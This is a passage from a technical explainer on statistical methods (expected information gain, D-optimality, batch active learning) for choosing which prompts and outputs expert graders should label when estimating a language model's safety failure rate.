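The setting that produced a result tends to give it an above-average probability, so including that setting makes the inner average too high and the estimate too low. A lower bound is convenient when an algorithm adjusts the experiment in small steps, because the algorithm can maximise the bound over the experiment and $q$ together. This simple version needs no $q$, but it cannot exceed $\log(L+1)$, because the numerator is one of the $L+1$ terms in the sum and the ratio is therefore at most $L+1$. With 100 extra draws the limit is 6.7 bits, which is ample for one safety label but not for a long series of them.

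| Estimate | Compared with the true EIG | Becomes exact when |
|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | Too high on average | Inner and outer draws both increase |
| Enumerated outcomes | Slightly too low on average | Draws increase |
| Variational, replacing the distribution of results | Bound from above | $q$ matches that distribution |
| Variational, replacing the posterior | Bound from below | $q$ matches the posterior |
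| Variational nested Monte Carlo | Bound from above | $q$ matches the posterior, or inner draws increase |
| Contrastive | Bound from below, at most $\log(L+1)$ | Extra draws increase |

A method that gives a lower bound and one that gives an upper bound together bracket the true value. But the bounds hold for exact averages, so an estimate from a finite number of simulated results can still fall on the wrong side of the true value.

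Multilevel Monte Carlo handles the nesting by starting with a rough estimate that uses few inner draws, then adding corrections that each estimate the effect of using more. The corrections get smaller and vary less as the number of draws grows, so the slowest ones need only a few repetitions. Huan and colleagues report that this restores the ordinary rate. Multi-fidelity methods apply similar reasoning to models of different speeds, using many runs of a fast model to reduce the noise in a few runs of a slow one. In *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain* (Coons and Huan, 2025), this cut the variance by a factor of ten to a hundred compared with single-model estimators in two tests, one of which involved simulations of turbulent flow. An evaluator could try the same with a small and a large language model as surrogates, if their predictions were closely correlated.

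### Getting credible draws

For ordinary safety labels, the information gain is quick to compute once the evaluator has posterior draws. It is harder to obtain draws that accurately represent the uncertainty remaining after the labels so far. Standard sampling methods can do this for a logistic regression with a handful of inputs, but they are impractical for a language model trained to predict expert labels, which has billions of parameters, so evaluators have to approximate.

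An ensemble is a set of surrogates trained separately, for example from different random starting points or on different resamples of the labels. The evaluator treats each one as a draw from the posterior. Because every member needs its own training run, an ensemble of language models might have only five members. Suppose again that one in twenty plausible parameter settings flags a prompt as dangerous. Even if the members behaved like true posterior draws, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five flagged the prompt, in which case its score would be zero.

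Running the members over the pool is expensive too. Five members would cost about $50 per round at a tenth of a cent per output, the price of the GPT-5.2 judge in the TikTok study. The example has 360 rounds of one label each after a random batch of 40 labels, so the total would be $18,000, slightly more than the $16,700 for the expert labels. A small model on the evaluator's own machines would cost much less.

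A Bayesian last layer avoids most of this computation. The evaluator runs a language model once on each prompt and output, and saves the numbers that the model computes just before its final step. These numbers are fixed inputs to a simple model, usually a logistic regression, and only its weights are uncertain. Drawing 100 sets of weights and scoring the pool takes seconds, but the method does not account for any uncertainty about the inputs. If a reply with a safe dose and a reply with a lethal one produce nearly the same numbers, every draw will give them nearly the same failure probability, and the EIG will not show that the surrogate cannot distinguish them.

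The Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameter values, measures how sharply the posterior falls off around them, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve of matching width. It is fast, and evaluators can apply it to the last layer of a network or, with further simplifications, to the whole network. Huan and colleagues discuss its use within nested Monte Carlo and caution that a bell curve can work poorly when the true posterior has a very different shape.

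Rare failures make such shapes likely. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate for some kind of prompt, and all 40 labels are safe. The central 95% of the exact posterior lies between 0.06% and 8.6%. A Laplace approximation on the log-odds scale, which logistic regression uses, gives 0.3% to 15%. Draws from it would exaggerate the chance of a high failure rate, so labels for these prompts would look more informative than they are.

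No approximation can make up for a lack of labeled failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, there is a 45% chance that the first 40 random labels include no unsafe output. The surrogate's estimates of what makes an output unsafe would then depend almost entirely on its prior, and so would the first EIG scores. Judge scores and a deliberately varied starting batch would give the surrogate more information.

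The posterior also changes with every label. If the evaluator refits the surrogate after each one while an expert on $500 an hour waits, a one-minute refit costs $8.33, or $3,000 over 360 rounds, which is the price of 72 labels. Keeping the old draws and reweighting them by Bayes' rule is cheaper, but a few draws soon hold most of the weight. A single unsafe label on the unfamiliar prompt reduces the effective number of draws from 100 to about 61. An evaluator can reweight for a few rounds and refit when the effective number gets too low, perhaps overnight.

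Using a language model's own stated beliefs as the posterior, as in BED-LLM, still takes a lot of computation. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, timed that method at 2,376 seconds per game of 20 Questions. They also found that it did only modestly better than the same model using ordinary reasoning, and blamed the quality of the model's own probabilities.

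### Learning the selection rule in advance

Amortised design moves the computation to before the experiment. Researchers train a neural network, called a policy, on many simulated experiments to make each choice directly from the results so far. The policy needs no refitting or EIG calculation while the expert waits. It can also learn to plan ahead, by making a choice that reveals little at first but makes later choices more informative.

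*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is the amortised method closest to prompt selection because it chooses from a fixed list of candidates. It trains one network both to choose the next candidate and to estimate the posterior. After each simulated result, the network receives a reward based on how much more probability its posterior gives to the true answer. In a test on locating hidden signal sources from measurements at chosen points, ALINE reached 8.9 nats on a lower bound on total information, compared with 7.7 for the best earlier policy and 5.2 for random choices. Training took 21 hours, after which choosing the measurements took 0.03 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for a method that optimised each one during the experiment. On an economics task, ALINE came close to the best earlier policy but did not beat it.

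These gains do not carry over reliably to other tasks. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on eight tasks, giving each method 12 hours of training on identical hardware. No method was best on every task, and ALINE did worse than random selection on several, although the version it tested closely matched ALINE's published results. The paper suggests two reasons. One is that ALINE chooses from a finite list of candidates, which is a handicap when the best choice could lie anywhere in a continuous range. This would not matter for a pool of prompts. The other is that ALINE's training rewards each choice only for its immediate gain, which would matter for prompts too. On several popular tasks, a well-tuned list of experiments fixed in advance was surprisingly competitive.

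Training details often mattered more than the choice of method. In the source-locating task, Deep Adaptive Design, an older policy, rose from 5.7 to 14.3 nats when the network also received the number of the current round. The contrastive bound also limited training, because with 2,000 extra draws the training score cannot exceed 7.6 nats. Deep Adaptive Design approached that limit within an hour, after which the score could no longer distinguish good policies from better ones.

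Kriz and colleagues applied amortisation to a language model by training a small Gemma model to reason about which question to ask next in 20 Questions, rewarding it by the EIG of each question. They could compute the EIG by enumeration because the possible animals came from a fixed list of 200 and the answers were yes, no or maybe. GPT-5 supplied the probability of each answer. The trained model took 39 seconds per game, 61 times faster than BED-LLM, and solved more games in most categories, including some it was not trained on. A version trained on diseases also asked better questions in simulated medical interviews. Diagnoses based on its questions were right in 94.7% of 95 skin cases, up from 90.5%, a difference of only four cases.

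For a single evaluation with 400 labels, amortisation makes little sense. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026), which builds on ALINE, reports that its policies take 12 to 20 hours to train per task, whereas scoring a whole pool by enumeration takes about a second per round and refitting a last layer is quick. An organisation that tests many models on similar prompts might save enough time overall to justify the training. But ALINE needs retraining whenever the prior changes, and a policy can do poorly on cases missing from its simulations. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model using only mammals and then tested it on identifying other animals, it did significantly worse than the model with no such training. A policy trained on simulated failures of familiar kinds might do just as badly when the target model fails in a new way.

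## D-optimality on prompt embeddings

An evaluator can avoid posterior draws altogether by combining a simple surrogate with an older rule for choosing inputs. Language models represent a text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings. Let the vector $x$ hold the embedding of a prompt and its output, with a 1 added so that the model can learn a general level. Logistic regression then predicts the label from a weighted sum of these numbers:

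$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = x^\top\theta$$

The left side is the log-odds that the output is unsafe, and $\theta$ is the vector of weights. D-optimality chooses the inputs that leave the least joint uncertainty about the weights. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, call it the most widely used design criterion.

### Information as a volume

Fisher information measures how tightly labels pin down a model's parameters. For a single parameter it is one number, and no unbiased estimate can have a variance below its inverse. For several weights it is a matrix. In logistic regression, each label adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to it, where $xx^\top$ is the table of all products of two entries of $x$. With a bell-curve prior on the weights, the total is

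$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

The sum runs over the graded prompts, and $\lambda I$ (a multiple of the identity matrix) stands for the prior. Without the prior, $M$ has no inverse until there are at least as many labels as weights.

The inverse of $M$ approximates the covariance of the weights, so the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, and D-optimality minimises it by maximising $\log\det M$. Huan and colleagues point out that rescaling or mixing the features does not change the best design under this criterion. This is useful for embeddings, which have no natural units, but the prior has to be transformed in the same way.

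Suppose the evaluator considers one more prompt, with label variance $w = p(1-p)$. Taking $M$ out as a factor gives

$$\det(M + w\,xx^\top) = \det(M)\,\det(I + w\,M^{-1}xx^\top)$$

The last matrix stretches space along one direction only, by a factor of $1 + w\,x^\top M^{-1}x$, so that factor is its determinant. The gain from the prompt is therefore

$$\log\det(M + w\,xx^\top) - \log\det M = \log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x\big)$$

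The Stanford lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use this formula to choose which comparisons to show people. The first factor, $p(1-p)$, is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 for an output that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and 0.02 for one with a 2% chance of being unsafe. The second factor, $x^\top M^{-1}x$, is the variance of the prompt's predicted log-odds. It is large when the embedding points in a direction that the graded prompts hardly cover, so it works as a distance from those prompts. A prompt scores highly only if both factors are reasonably large.

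### When it matches expected information gain

For ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, D-optimality and EIG choose the same design. The posterior is then also Gaussian, and the entropy of a Gaussian is half the log determinant of its covariance plus a constant. The covariance is $M^{-1}$, with $1/\sigma^2$ (the inverse of the noise variance) in place of $p(1-p)$, so

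$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log\det M_{\text{after}} - \log\det M_{\text{before}}\big)$$

The starting matrix is fixed, so maximising the EIG also maximises $\det M_{\text{after}}$. As in *ProEval*, the formula does not include the labels, so the evaluator could choose every prompt in advance.

With yes-or-no labels, the match is approximate. For the unfamiliar prompt from earlier, whose failure probability is either 0.1 or 0.9, the log-odds have a variance of 4.8. Half the D-optimality gain is 0.57 bits, close to the true EIG of 0.53. The disputed and routine prompts both score zero, as before, because their log-odds have no variance.

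The approximation does much worse on hidden dangers. In the earlier example, one plausible parameter setting in twenty gives a prompt a 0.9 chance of failure and the others give it 0.01, so its EIG is 0.20 bits. D-optimality replaces these two clusters of belief with one bell curve and uses a single value of $p$ near its centre, about 0.014. Labels hardly vary at that value, so the score drops to 0.02 bits. An evaluator who used D-optimality alone would probably never grade such a prompt.

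But the score has no sampling noise, so prompts don't reach the top of the ranking by chance. It can also take very little computation. With 1,000 numbers per embedding and the predicted probabilities held fixed, updating all 10,000 scores after a new label takes about 11 million multiplications, compared with a billion for 100 posterior draws. Refitting the surrogate changes the probabilities, so every score must then be recomputed from scratch. This takes about ten billion multiplications, or 25 million if the embeddings are compressed to 50 numbers.

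Compression also makes sense statistically. Four hundred labels can cover at most 400 of 1,000 directions, and $M$ contains only the prior in the rest, so nearly every ungraded prompt would look new. Even 50 weights are a lot to learn from the about eight failures in a random sample of 400.

The gain from adding a prompt also depends on the length of its embedding vector. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) describes the same gain formula for choosing training prompts, but with each vector multiplied by the square root of the total length of the responses to that prompt. The paper notes that this could favour prompts with long responses. A safety evaluator who does not want to pay experts to read the longest outputs could scale all embeddings to equal length before choosing prompts.

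### Two places on the curve

The simplest surrogate with an intercept has one feature, such as the judge score. If the label were a continuous measurement that rose linearly with the judge score, D-optimality would put half the labels at the lowest score in the pool and half at the highest, because points far apart give the most precise estimate of a line's slope.

A logistic curve flattens at both ends, so outputs at the extremes receive nearly the same label every time and reveal little. For two groups of equal size, the determinant is proportional to

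$$(x_2 - x_1)^2\; p_1(1-p_1)\; p_2(1-p_2)$$

The first factor favours distant points and the others favour points near the middle. If the groups sit at log-odds of $-c$ and $+c$, the best compromise is the $c$ that maximises $c\,p(1-p)$, which is 1.54. The failure probabilities there are 0.176 and 0.824. (If the slope were already known and only the level were missing, the best place would be 0.5, as the Stanford slides show for a one-parameter model. Labels at a single point cannot reveal a slope.)

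However, to find outputs that fail 18% and 82% of the time, the evaluator needs to know the curve that the labels are meant to estimate. A design based on a guess at this curve is called locally optimal. Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency a design loses from a wrong guess when the midpoint of the curve is known but the slope is not. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many labels as the best design to reach the same precision.

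| True slope | Design for slope 0.5 | Design for slope 1 | Design for slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 57.6% | 100% |

The worst case occurs when the evaluator expects a shallow curve but the true one is steep. The evaluator then picks outputs so far apart that 99.8% of one group are unsafe and 99.8% of the other are safe, and 400 labels give about as much information as 23 optimally chosen ones. Designing for the middle slope keeps efficiency at or above 57.6%.

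A more systematic compromise is to average $\log\det M$ over a prior for the parameters. The best design may then have labels in more than two places, since each plausible curve has its own informative region. In a pool, this means averaging over parameter draws again, which gives up some of the savings. The evaluator can instead start with a guess and refit the curve between rounds, although the first refits will still be guesses if the starting batch contains no failures.

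*On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (Idais, 2026) compared the locally optimal design with the design that does best on average over a prior, using a logistic model with one feature between 0 and 1. When the prior was narrow, the local design was less than 0.01% less efficient. When the prior was wide, the best average design used three groups of inputs instead of two, with about 46% of the labels at one end of the range and 27% at each of the other two places. The two-group local design was then 6% to 7% less efficient. These losses can't be compared directly with the 5.7% efficiency in the table, because Idais measured them against the best compromise over the prior, not against the design that someone who knew the true curve would choose. The feature also had a limited range, so a bad guess could not push the inputs far out.

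### When nothing in the pool fails often

Atkinson and Woods suggest, as a rule of thumb, that informative experiments have success probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85. Most safety pools contain few such outputs, or none. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that two groups of inputs are still enough when every available input has a success probability on the same side of 50%, and that one group can be the inputs closest to 50%. For an evaluator, these are the outputs most likely to be unsafe.

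The example from Idais describes such a pool once the two labels are swapped. Failure probabilities run from 0.25% to 4.7%, and the locally optimal design spends half the labels on prompts with a 4.7% failure probability and half on prompts at about 0.65%. When failures are rare, the second group should fail roughly a seventh as often as the first. Its failure rate has to differ enough from the first group's to reveal the slope, but still be high enough to measure.

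This is the best design for that pool, but each label is worth only about a thirteenth as much as it would be if the pool also contained outputs that failed 18% and 82% of the time. Of 400 labels, about eleven would be unsafe, nearly all in the first group. The second group would have a 27% chance of containing no failures, in which case the data alone would not limit how steep the curve could be. The determinant does not reflect this risk, because treating the plausible weights as an ellipsoid assumes enough safe and unsafe labels.

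### Criteria aimed at predictions or at the failure rate

D-optimality gives all the weights equal importance. An evaluator who cares about predictions can use I-optimality, also called V-optimality, which minimises the average variance of the predictions over the pool. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, in ordinary regression, a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance, provided the labels can be divided among the inputs in any proportions. A different design may minimise the average variance.

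If only one quantity matters, the matching criterion is c-optimality. The surrogate's estimate of the failure rate is the average of its predicted probabilities over all $N$ prompts. A small change in the weights moves that average in proportion to

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(1-p_j)\,x_j$$

so its variance is about $c^\top M^{-1}c$. One more label on a prompt with vector $x$ and label variance $w$ lowers this variance by

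$$\frac{w\,(x^\top M^{-1}c)^2}{1 + w\,x^\top M^{-1}x}$$

The numerator is large only if the prompt's log-odds vary together with the pool's failure rate. The 20 prompts about animal anaesthetics hardly affect that rate, so they would score low here even if D-optimality ranked them highly for being unlike the prompts graded so far.

Suppose that in the running example the surrogate's only feature is whether a prompt asks about drug doses, and that the failure rates are 20% for the 500 dosing prompts and about 1% for the other 9,500. The table below shows how differently the criteria would divide the 400 labels. The standard errors are in percentage points and are not corrected for the small size of the dosing group. The last column weights the two failure rates by each group's share of the pool, except for the random sample, which uses the plain share of unsafe labels.

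| Design | Dosing labels | Other labels | Error, dosing rate | Error, other rate | Error, pool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 20 | about 380 | 8.9 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| D-optimal | 200 | 200 | 2.8 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| I-optimal | 189 | 211 | 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| c-optimal | 68 | 332 | 4.9 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

D-optimality suits an evaluator who wants to learn where failures come from. It estimates the dosing rate three times as precisely as a random sample, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the pool's overall failure rate. The c-optimal design estimates the overall rate as precisely with 400 labels as a random sample would with 573, and it still estimates the dosing rate more precisely than the random sample does. However, the evaluator would need to know both failure rates already to find the c-optimal split.

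I-optimality also depends on the scale of the predictions, which in the table is probability. If the evaluator measured errors in log-odds, as many statistical packages do by default, the dosing prompts would get only 22 labels. Going from 1% to 2% is a large step in log-odds, so the rare failures among the other prompts are much harder to predict on that scale.

### Experiments with language models

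Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested D-optimality on language-model embeddings in *Reviving The Classics*. They wanted to train reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce the kind people prefer. Each label records which of two responses is better. The chance that the first one wins follows a logistic curve in the difference between the two embeddings, so the formulas above apply with $x$ as that difference. They used the last hidden layer of a small neural network as features and retrained the network after each batch of labels.

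The study compared eight selection rules on two sets of prompts, Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful data, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each round started with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. Each rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people. Shen and colleagues then tested the trained models on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured how well each model ranked the responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was.

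D-optimality did better than the other six rules and varied less between runs, whether or not it counted the information from earlier rounds. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved both versions further. Both versions beat predictive entropy, which measures only how uncertain the label is, and a determinant without the $p(1-p)$ weights, which measures only how varied the embeddings are. This is decent evidence for multiplying the two factors. D-optimality also did better than BatchBALD, a batch form of EIG. Shen and colleagues suggest that the full Bayesian approach is less stable because it also has to allow for uncertainty in the earlier layers.

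These are gains in training, not in evaluation accuracy. A reward model only has to rank responses correctly. The networks in this study had no intercept in their final layer because comparisons between responses cannot determine the overall level of the scores, which an evaluator needs to estimate a failure rate. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also applies D-optimality to last-layer features, but again to train a model on preferences. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024) report saving 50% of annotation costs in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, but this is also a training result. They selected prompts by uncertainty or diversity, without D-optimality, and measured the trained model's scores.

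*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the evaluator's problem, because it chooses which items humans label in order to rank existing models accurately. Its rule minimises the summed variance of the models' ranking scores, which is the aim of c-optimality when there is only one score. An item is more likely to be selected if its label is more variable or it has more influence on the scores, and less likely if it costs more to label. Every item has at least a set minimum probability of selection, so the estimate can correct for the uneven selection. D-optimality simply takes the highest-scoring prompts, so it provides no selection probabilities for this correction.

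On simulated data with 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000 labels, this rule reduced the mean squared error by 8%, 4% and 15% for three kinds of ranking score, compared with random selection. The 95% intervals over 50 runs overlapped in all three cases, so the differences could be due to chance. Even if the 15% reduction is real, it would be like having about 470 labels on randomly selected prompts instead of 400.

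## Choosing a batch of prompts at once

Most of the methods so far pick one prompt, wait for its label and refit the surrogate before picking the next. But experts usually set aside an afternoon for grading, several may grade in parallel, and they charge for time spent waiting. The evaluator therefore usually has to choose a whole batch before seeing any of its labels. In the running example, refitting after every 20 labels instead of after each one would cut the cost of waiting from $3,000 to $150.

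Scoring every prompt once and taking the 20 highest scores wastes labels because similar prompts get similar scores. If a prompt about a missing dose warning scores highly, so do its near-duplicates, and the batch may contain little else. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) demonstrated the problem in *BatchBALD* with images of handwritten digits. They added two slightly noisy copies of every image to the pool and chose images to label in batches of ten. Choosing the ten images with the highest EIG scores produced a worse classifier than choosing images at random.

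### The information in a set of labels

The remedy is to score the batch as a whole. Its joint EIG is the expected drop in uncertainty about $\theta$ from all $b$ labels together:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x_1,\dots,x_b) = H[y_1,\dots,y_b] - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y_i \mid \theta, x_i]\big]$$

The sum on the right is easy to compute because the surrogate treats the labels as independent once $\theta$ is fixed. The entropy on the left is harder to compute because it depends on how the labels vary together.

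Two prompts like the unfamiliar one from earlier are each worth 0.53 bits on their own. If the surrogate always gives both the same failure probability, 0.1 in half of the draws and 0.9 in the other half, the chance that both outputs are unsafe is $(0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41$. The chance that both are safe is also 0.41, and each mixed result has a chance of 0.09. The entropy of the pair is 1.68 bits. Subtracting 0.47 bits for each label leaves 0.74 bits, so the second prompt adds only 0.21 bits. Adding the separate scores would give 1.06 bits, which is right only if the two prompts depend on unrelated parameters.

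| Near-copies in the batch | Sum of separate EIGs | Joint EIG | Added by the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

A pool of 10,000 prompts contains about $4 \times 10^{61}$ possible batches of 20, too many to score. A greedy algorithm instead builds one batch by repeatedly adding the prompt that raises the joint EIG most. This works well because the joint EIG is submodular, meaning that a prompt never adds more to a batch than it would add to a subset of that batch.

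The reason is visible in the gain from adding prompt $x$ to a batch $A$:

$$H[y_x \mid y_A] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y_x \mid \theta, x]\big]$$

As $A$ grows, the first term falls or stays the same, since more labels never increase the average uncertainty about $y_x$. The second term does not change, because with $\theta$ fixed the other labels carry no information about $y_x$.

Submodularity limits how much less information the greedy batch can have than the best possible batch. If the greedy batch is $g$ bits short at some step, adding all $b$ prompts of the best batch would close the gap, and because of diminishing returns their separate gains sum to at least $g$. At least one of them must therefore add $g/b$ or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step shrinks the gap to at most $1 - 1/b$ of its previous size, so after $b$ steps the gap is less than $1/e$ of the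 best batch's information, and the greedy batch has at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of it. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger constant share unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The guarantee depends on which unknown is chosen. In the earlier example, the unknown is whether two outputs get the same grade, and only the second label adds information, so returns increase. Krause and Guestrin use the same structure as their counterexample. The guarantee also doesn't cover the pool's failure rate, because knowing it would not make the labels independent. Two dosing outputs, for example, would still tend to get the same grade. A strict grader who marks the whole batch makes the labels dependent in a similar way,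 unless the surrogate has a parameter for strictness.

The guarantee also does not extend to the value of labels for a decision, as Krause and Guestrin's *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows. If a developer will delay a release only after three unsafe outputs, the first label cannot change the decision, so a greedy algorithm would assign it no value.

Errors in the estimated gains weaken the guarantee too. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, Krause and Guestrin show that a greedy batch of $L$ labels can lose up to a further $2L\varepsilon$. With 20 labels and errors of up to 0.01 bits, this further loss could reach 0.4 bits. The standard deviation calculated earlier for a score from 100 draws was 0.07 bits, and errors of up to that size would raise the possible loss to 2.8 bits. If the best batch were worth 4 bits, the guaranteed minimum would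 then be below zero, although the batch might still be good.

When some outputs take longer to grade than others, the evaluator can divide each prompt's gain by the time its output takes to grade. Krause and Guestrin recover the 63% guarantee for this case by trying every set of three starting prompts, but the computation grows with the fifth power of the pool's size. A faster version guarantees half as much.

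### Computing the joint score

BatchBALD is this greedy algorithm with the joint EIG as its score. The slow part is computing the entropy of the batch, since $b$ yes-or-no labels have $2^b$ combinations. Adding the twentieth prompt requires going through about a million combinations for every candidate. With 100 draws and 10,000 candidates, that takes a trillion multiplications, or about 17 minutes at the laptop speed assumed earlier, and each further prompt doubles the time. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal therefore enumerate the combinations for the first few items and then switch to a random sample of 10,000 combinations.

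Sampling combinations still requires many posterior draws. A hundred draws can represent only a hundred different states of the world, so the estimated joint EIG cannot exceed $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. Thirteen unrelated prompts worth 0.53 bits each would together pass that limit. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) points out that, in the worst case, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the size of the batch.

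On the ordinary digit images without copies, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy after 200 labels, while choosing the images with the highest separate scores took 250, both in batches of ten. BatchBALD nearly matched the results of choosing one image at a time. The digit classes were balanced, though, whereas a pool with a 2% failure rate is very unbalanced. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal warn that neither method works well when the test set is unbalanced, because both choose images to learn about all classes regardless of how common they are.

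*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) approximates the joint score to make large batches computationally feasible. Hu and Mussmann instead simulate the missing labels. After each choice, their method draws a plausible label for the chosen prompt, refits the surrogate as if the label were real, and scores the remaining prompts again. It runs ten parallel versions with different simulated labels and averages their scores. Once the batch is complete, real labels replace the simulated ones. The method never needs the joint probability of more than two labels, but a batch of 20 takes 200 refits.

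Their tests resemble the running example more closely than most tests do. The surrogate was a Bayesian logistic regression on fixed embeddings, most of the labels were yes-or-no with few positives, and batches held 10 or 20 items. Across eleven datasets, the method's final accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than that of choosing the highest-scoring items, when both used EPIG, the prediction-oriented score described earlier. In a separate comparison, choosing items in batches of 20 mostly matched choosing them one at a time. BatchBALD could not finish even one batch of 20 in the time allowed. The tests measured the accuracy of a classifier, not of an estimated failure rate.

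### Random choice and determinants

Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, propose picking prompts at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. This fix takes much less computation. In the version they recommend for EIG, the probability is proportional to $\mathrm{EIG}(x)^\beta$. A $\beta$ of zero gives a uniform random draw, and a very large $\beta$ selects the highest-scoring prompts. The other versions base the probability on an exponential of the score or on the score's rank.

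Suppose the 500 dosing prompts each score 0.53 bits and the other 9,500 each score 0.05. Choosing the 20 highest-scoring prompts would fill the batch with dosing prompts, while sampling with $\beta = 1$ would select about seven. Those seven could still be near-copies of one another, because the method does not account for similarity between prompts. But every prompt with a positive score has a known chance of selection at each draw, which an evaluator can use to correct the estimated failure rate.

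Randomised selection adds negligible computation. For a pool of 10,000 images with ten classes, it took 0.2 seconds to select ten items, while BatchBALD took 566 seconds. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues found the accuracy of the two comparable on the repeated digits and recommend $\beta = 1$ as a default. Hu and Mussmann found that default less reliable. In their tests, all three randomised versions did better than selecting the highest-scoring items when the score was EIG for the parameters. With EPIG, they matched the best method less often than selecting the highest-scoring items did. An evaluator with one budget of 400 labels has none to spare for tuning $\beta$.

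The determinant criterion from the previous section offers a way to account for overlap directly. When the evaluator adds prompt $x$ with label variance $w$ to the batch, the inverse information matrix changes by a rank-one update, the outer product of a single vector with itself:

$$M^{-1} \leftarrow M^{-1} - \frac{w\,(M^{-1}x)(M^{-1}x)^\top}{1 + w\,x^\top M^{-1}x}$$

The variance of the log-odds for any other prompt $z$ therefore falls by $w\,(z^\top M^{-1}x)^2/(1 + w\,x^\top M^{-1}x)$. The drop is large for prompts whose embeddings resemble $x$ and zero for those whose log-odds are uncorrelated with those of $x$ under the surrogate. For the pair of identical prompts, the approximate information is 0.57 bits for the first and 0.31 for the second. The exact values are 0.53 and 0.21, so the criterion penalises duplicates somewhat too little. The update needs no labels as long as the predicted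 probabilities stay fixed within the batch. The log determinant is submodular under the same condition, so the 63% guarantee applies to it too.

The table compares the work needed to choose a batch of 20 from 10,000 prompts, with 100 draws and 1,000 numbers per embedding. The row for simulated labels assumes EPIG with 500 target prompts.

| Method | Accounts for overlap | Approximate multiplications |
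|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | No | 1 billion |
| Randomised selection | Only by chance | 1 billion |
| BatchBALD, all combinations | Yes | 2 trillion |
| BatchBALD, up to 10,000 combinations | Yes, with more noise | 150 billion |
| Simulated labels, ten versions | Yes | 300 billion, plus 200 refits |
| Greedy determinant | Yes, through the embeddings | 10 billion |

Compressing each embedding to 50 numbers cuts the last figure to about 35 million. All these computations cost little compared with 20 expert labels, so computing cost alone is a weak reason to ignore overlap in a batch of this size.

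### BAL-PM and human preference labels

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) applied batch selection to prompts on a large scale. Its method, BAL-PM, chose pairs of summaries for people to label with the one they preferred. The pool held 92,858 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts, all Reddit posts. Choosing the pairs with the highest expected information gain (EIG) sometimes selected the same post more than ten times in one batch, and only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were distinct.

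BAL-PM adds a term for the entropy of the chosen prompts, meaning how widely they spread over the embedding space. Up to constants, the score is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt $x$ to its 13th-nearest neighbour, so it is large in sparse regions. $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts closer to $x$ than that neighbour, $d$ is a tuning constant, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With the settings in the paper, the first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.003. The distances never change, and the EIG scores stay fixed within a batch, so only the counts need updating after each choice.

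BAL-PM estimated EIG with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Starting with 320 labels and adding 320 per round, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences on held-out Reddit posts equally well. Taking the highest EIG scores gave no saving on these posts. On CNN and Daily Mail news articles, used only to test generalisation, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random selection. After 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the whole pool. Removing either the EIG or the entropy term made the results worse. Replacing EIG with predictive entropy also made them worse, as expected when human labellers agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

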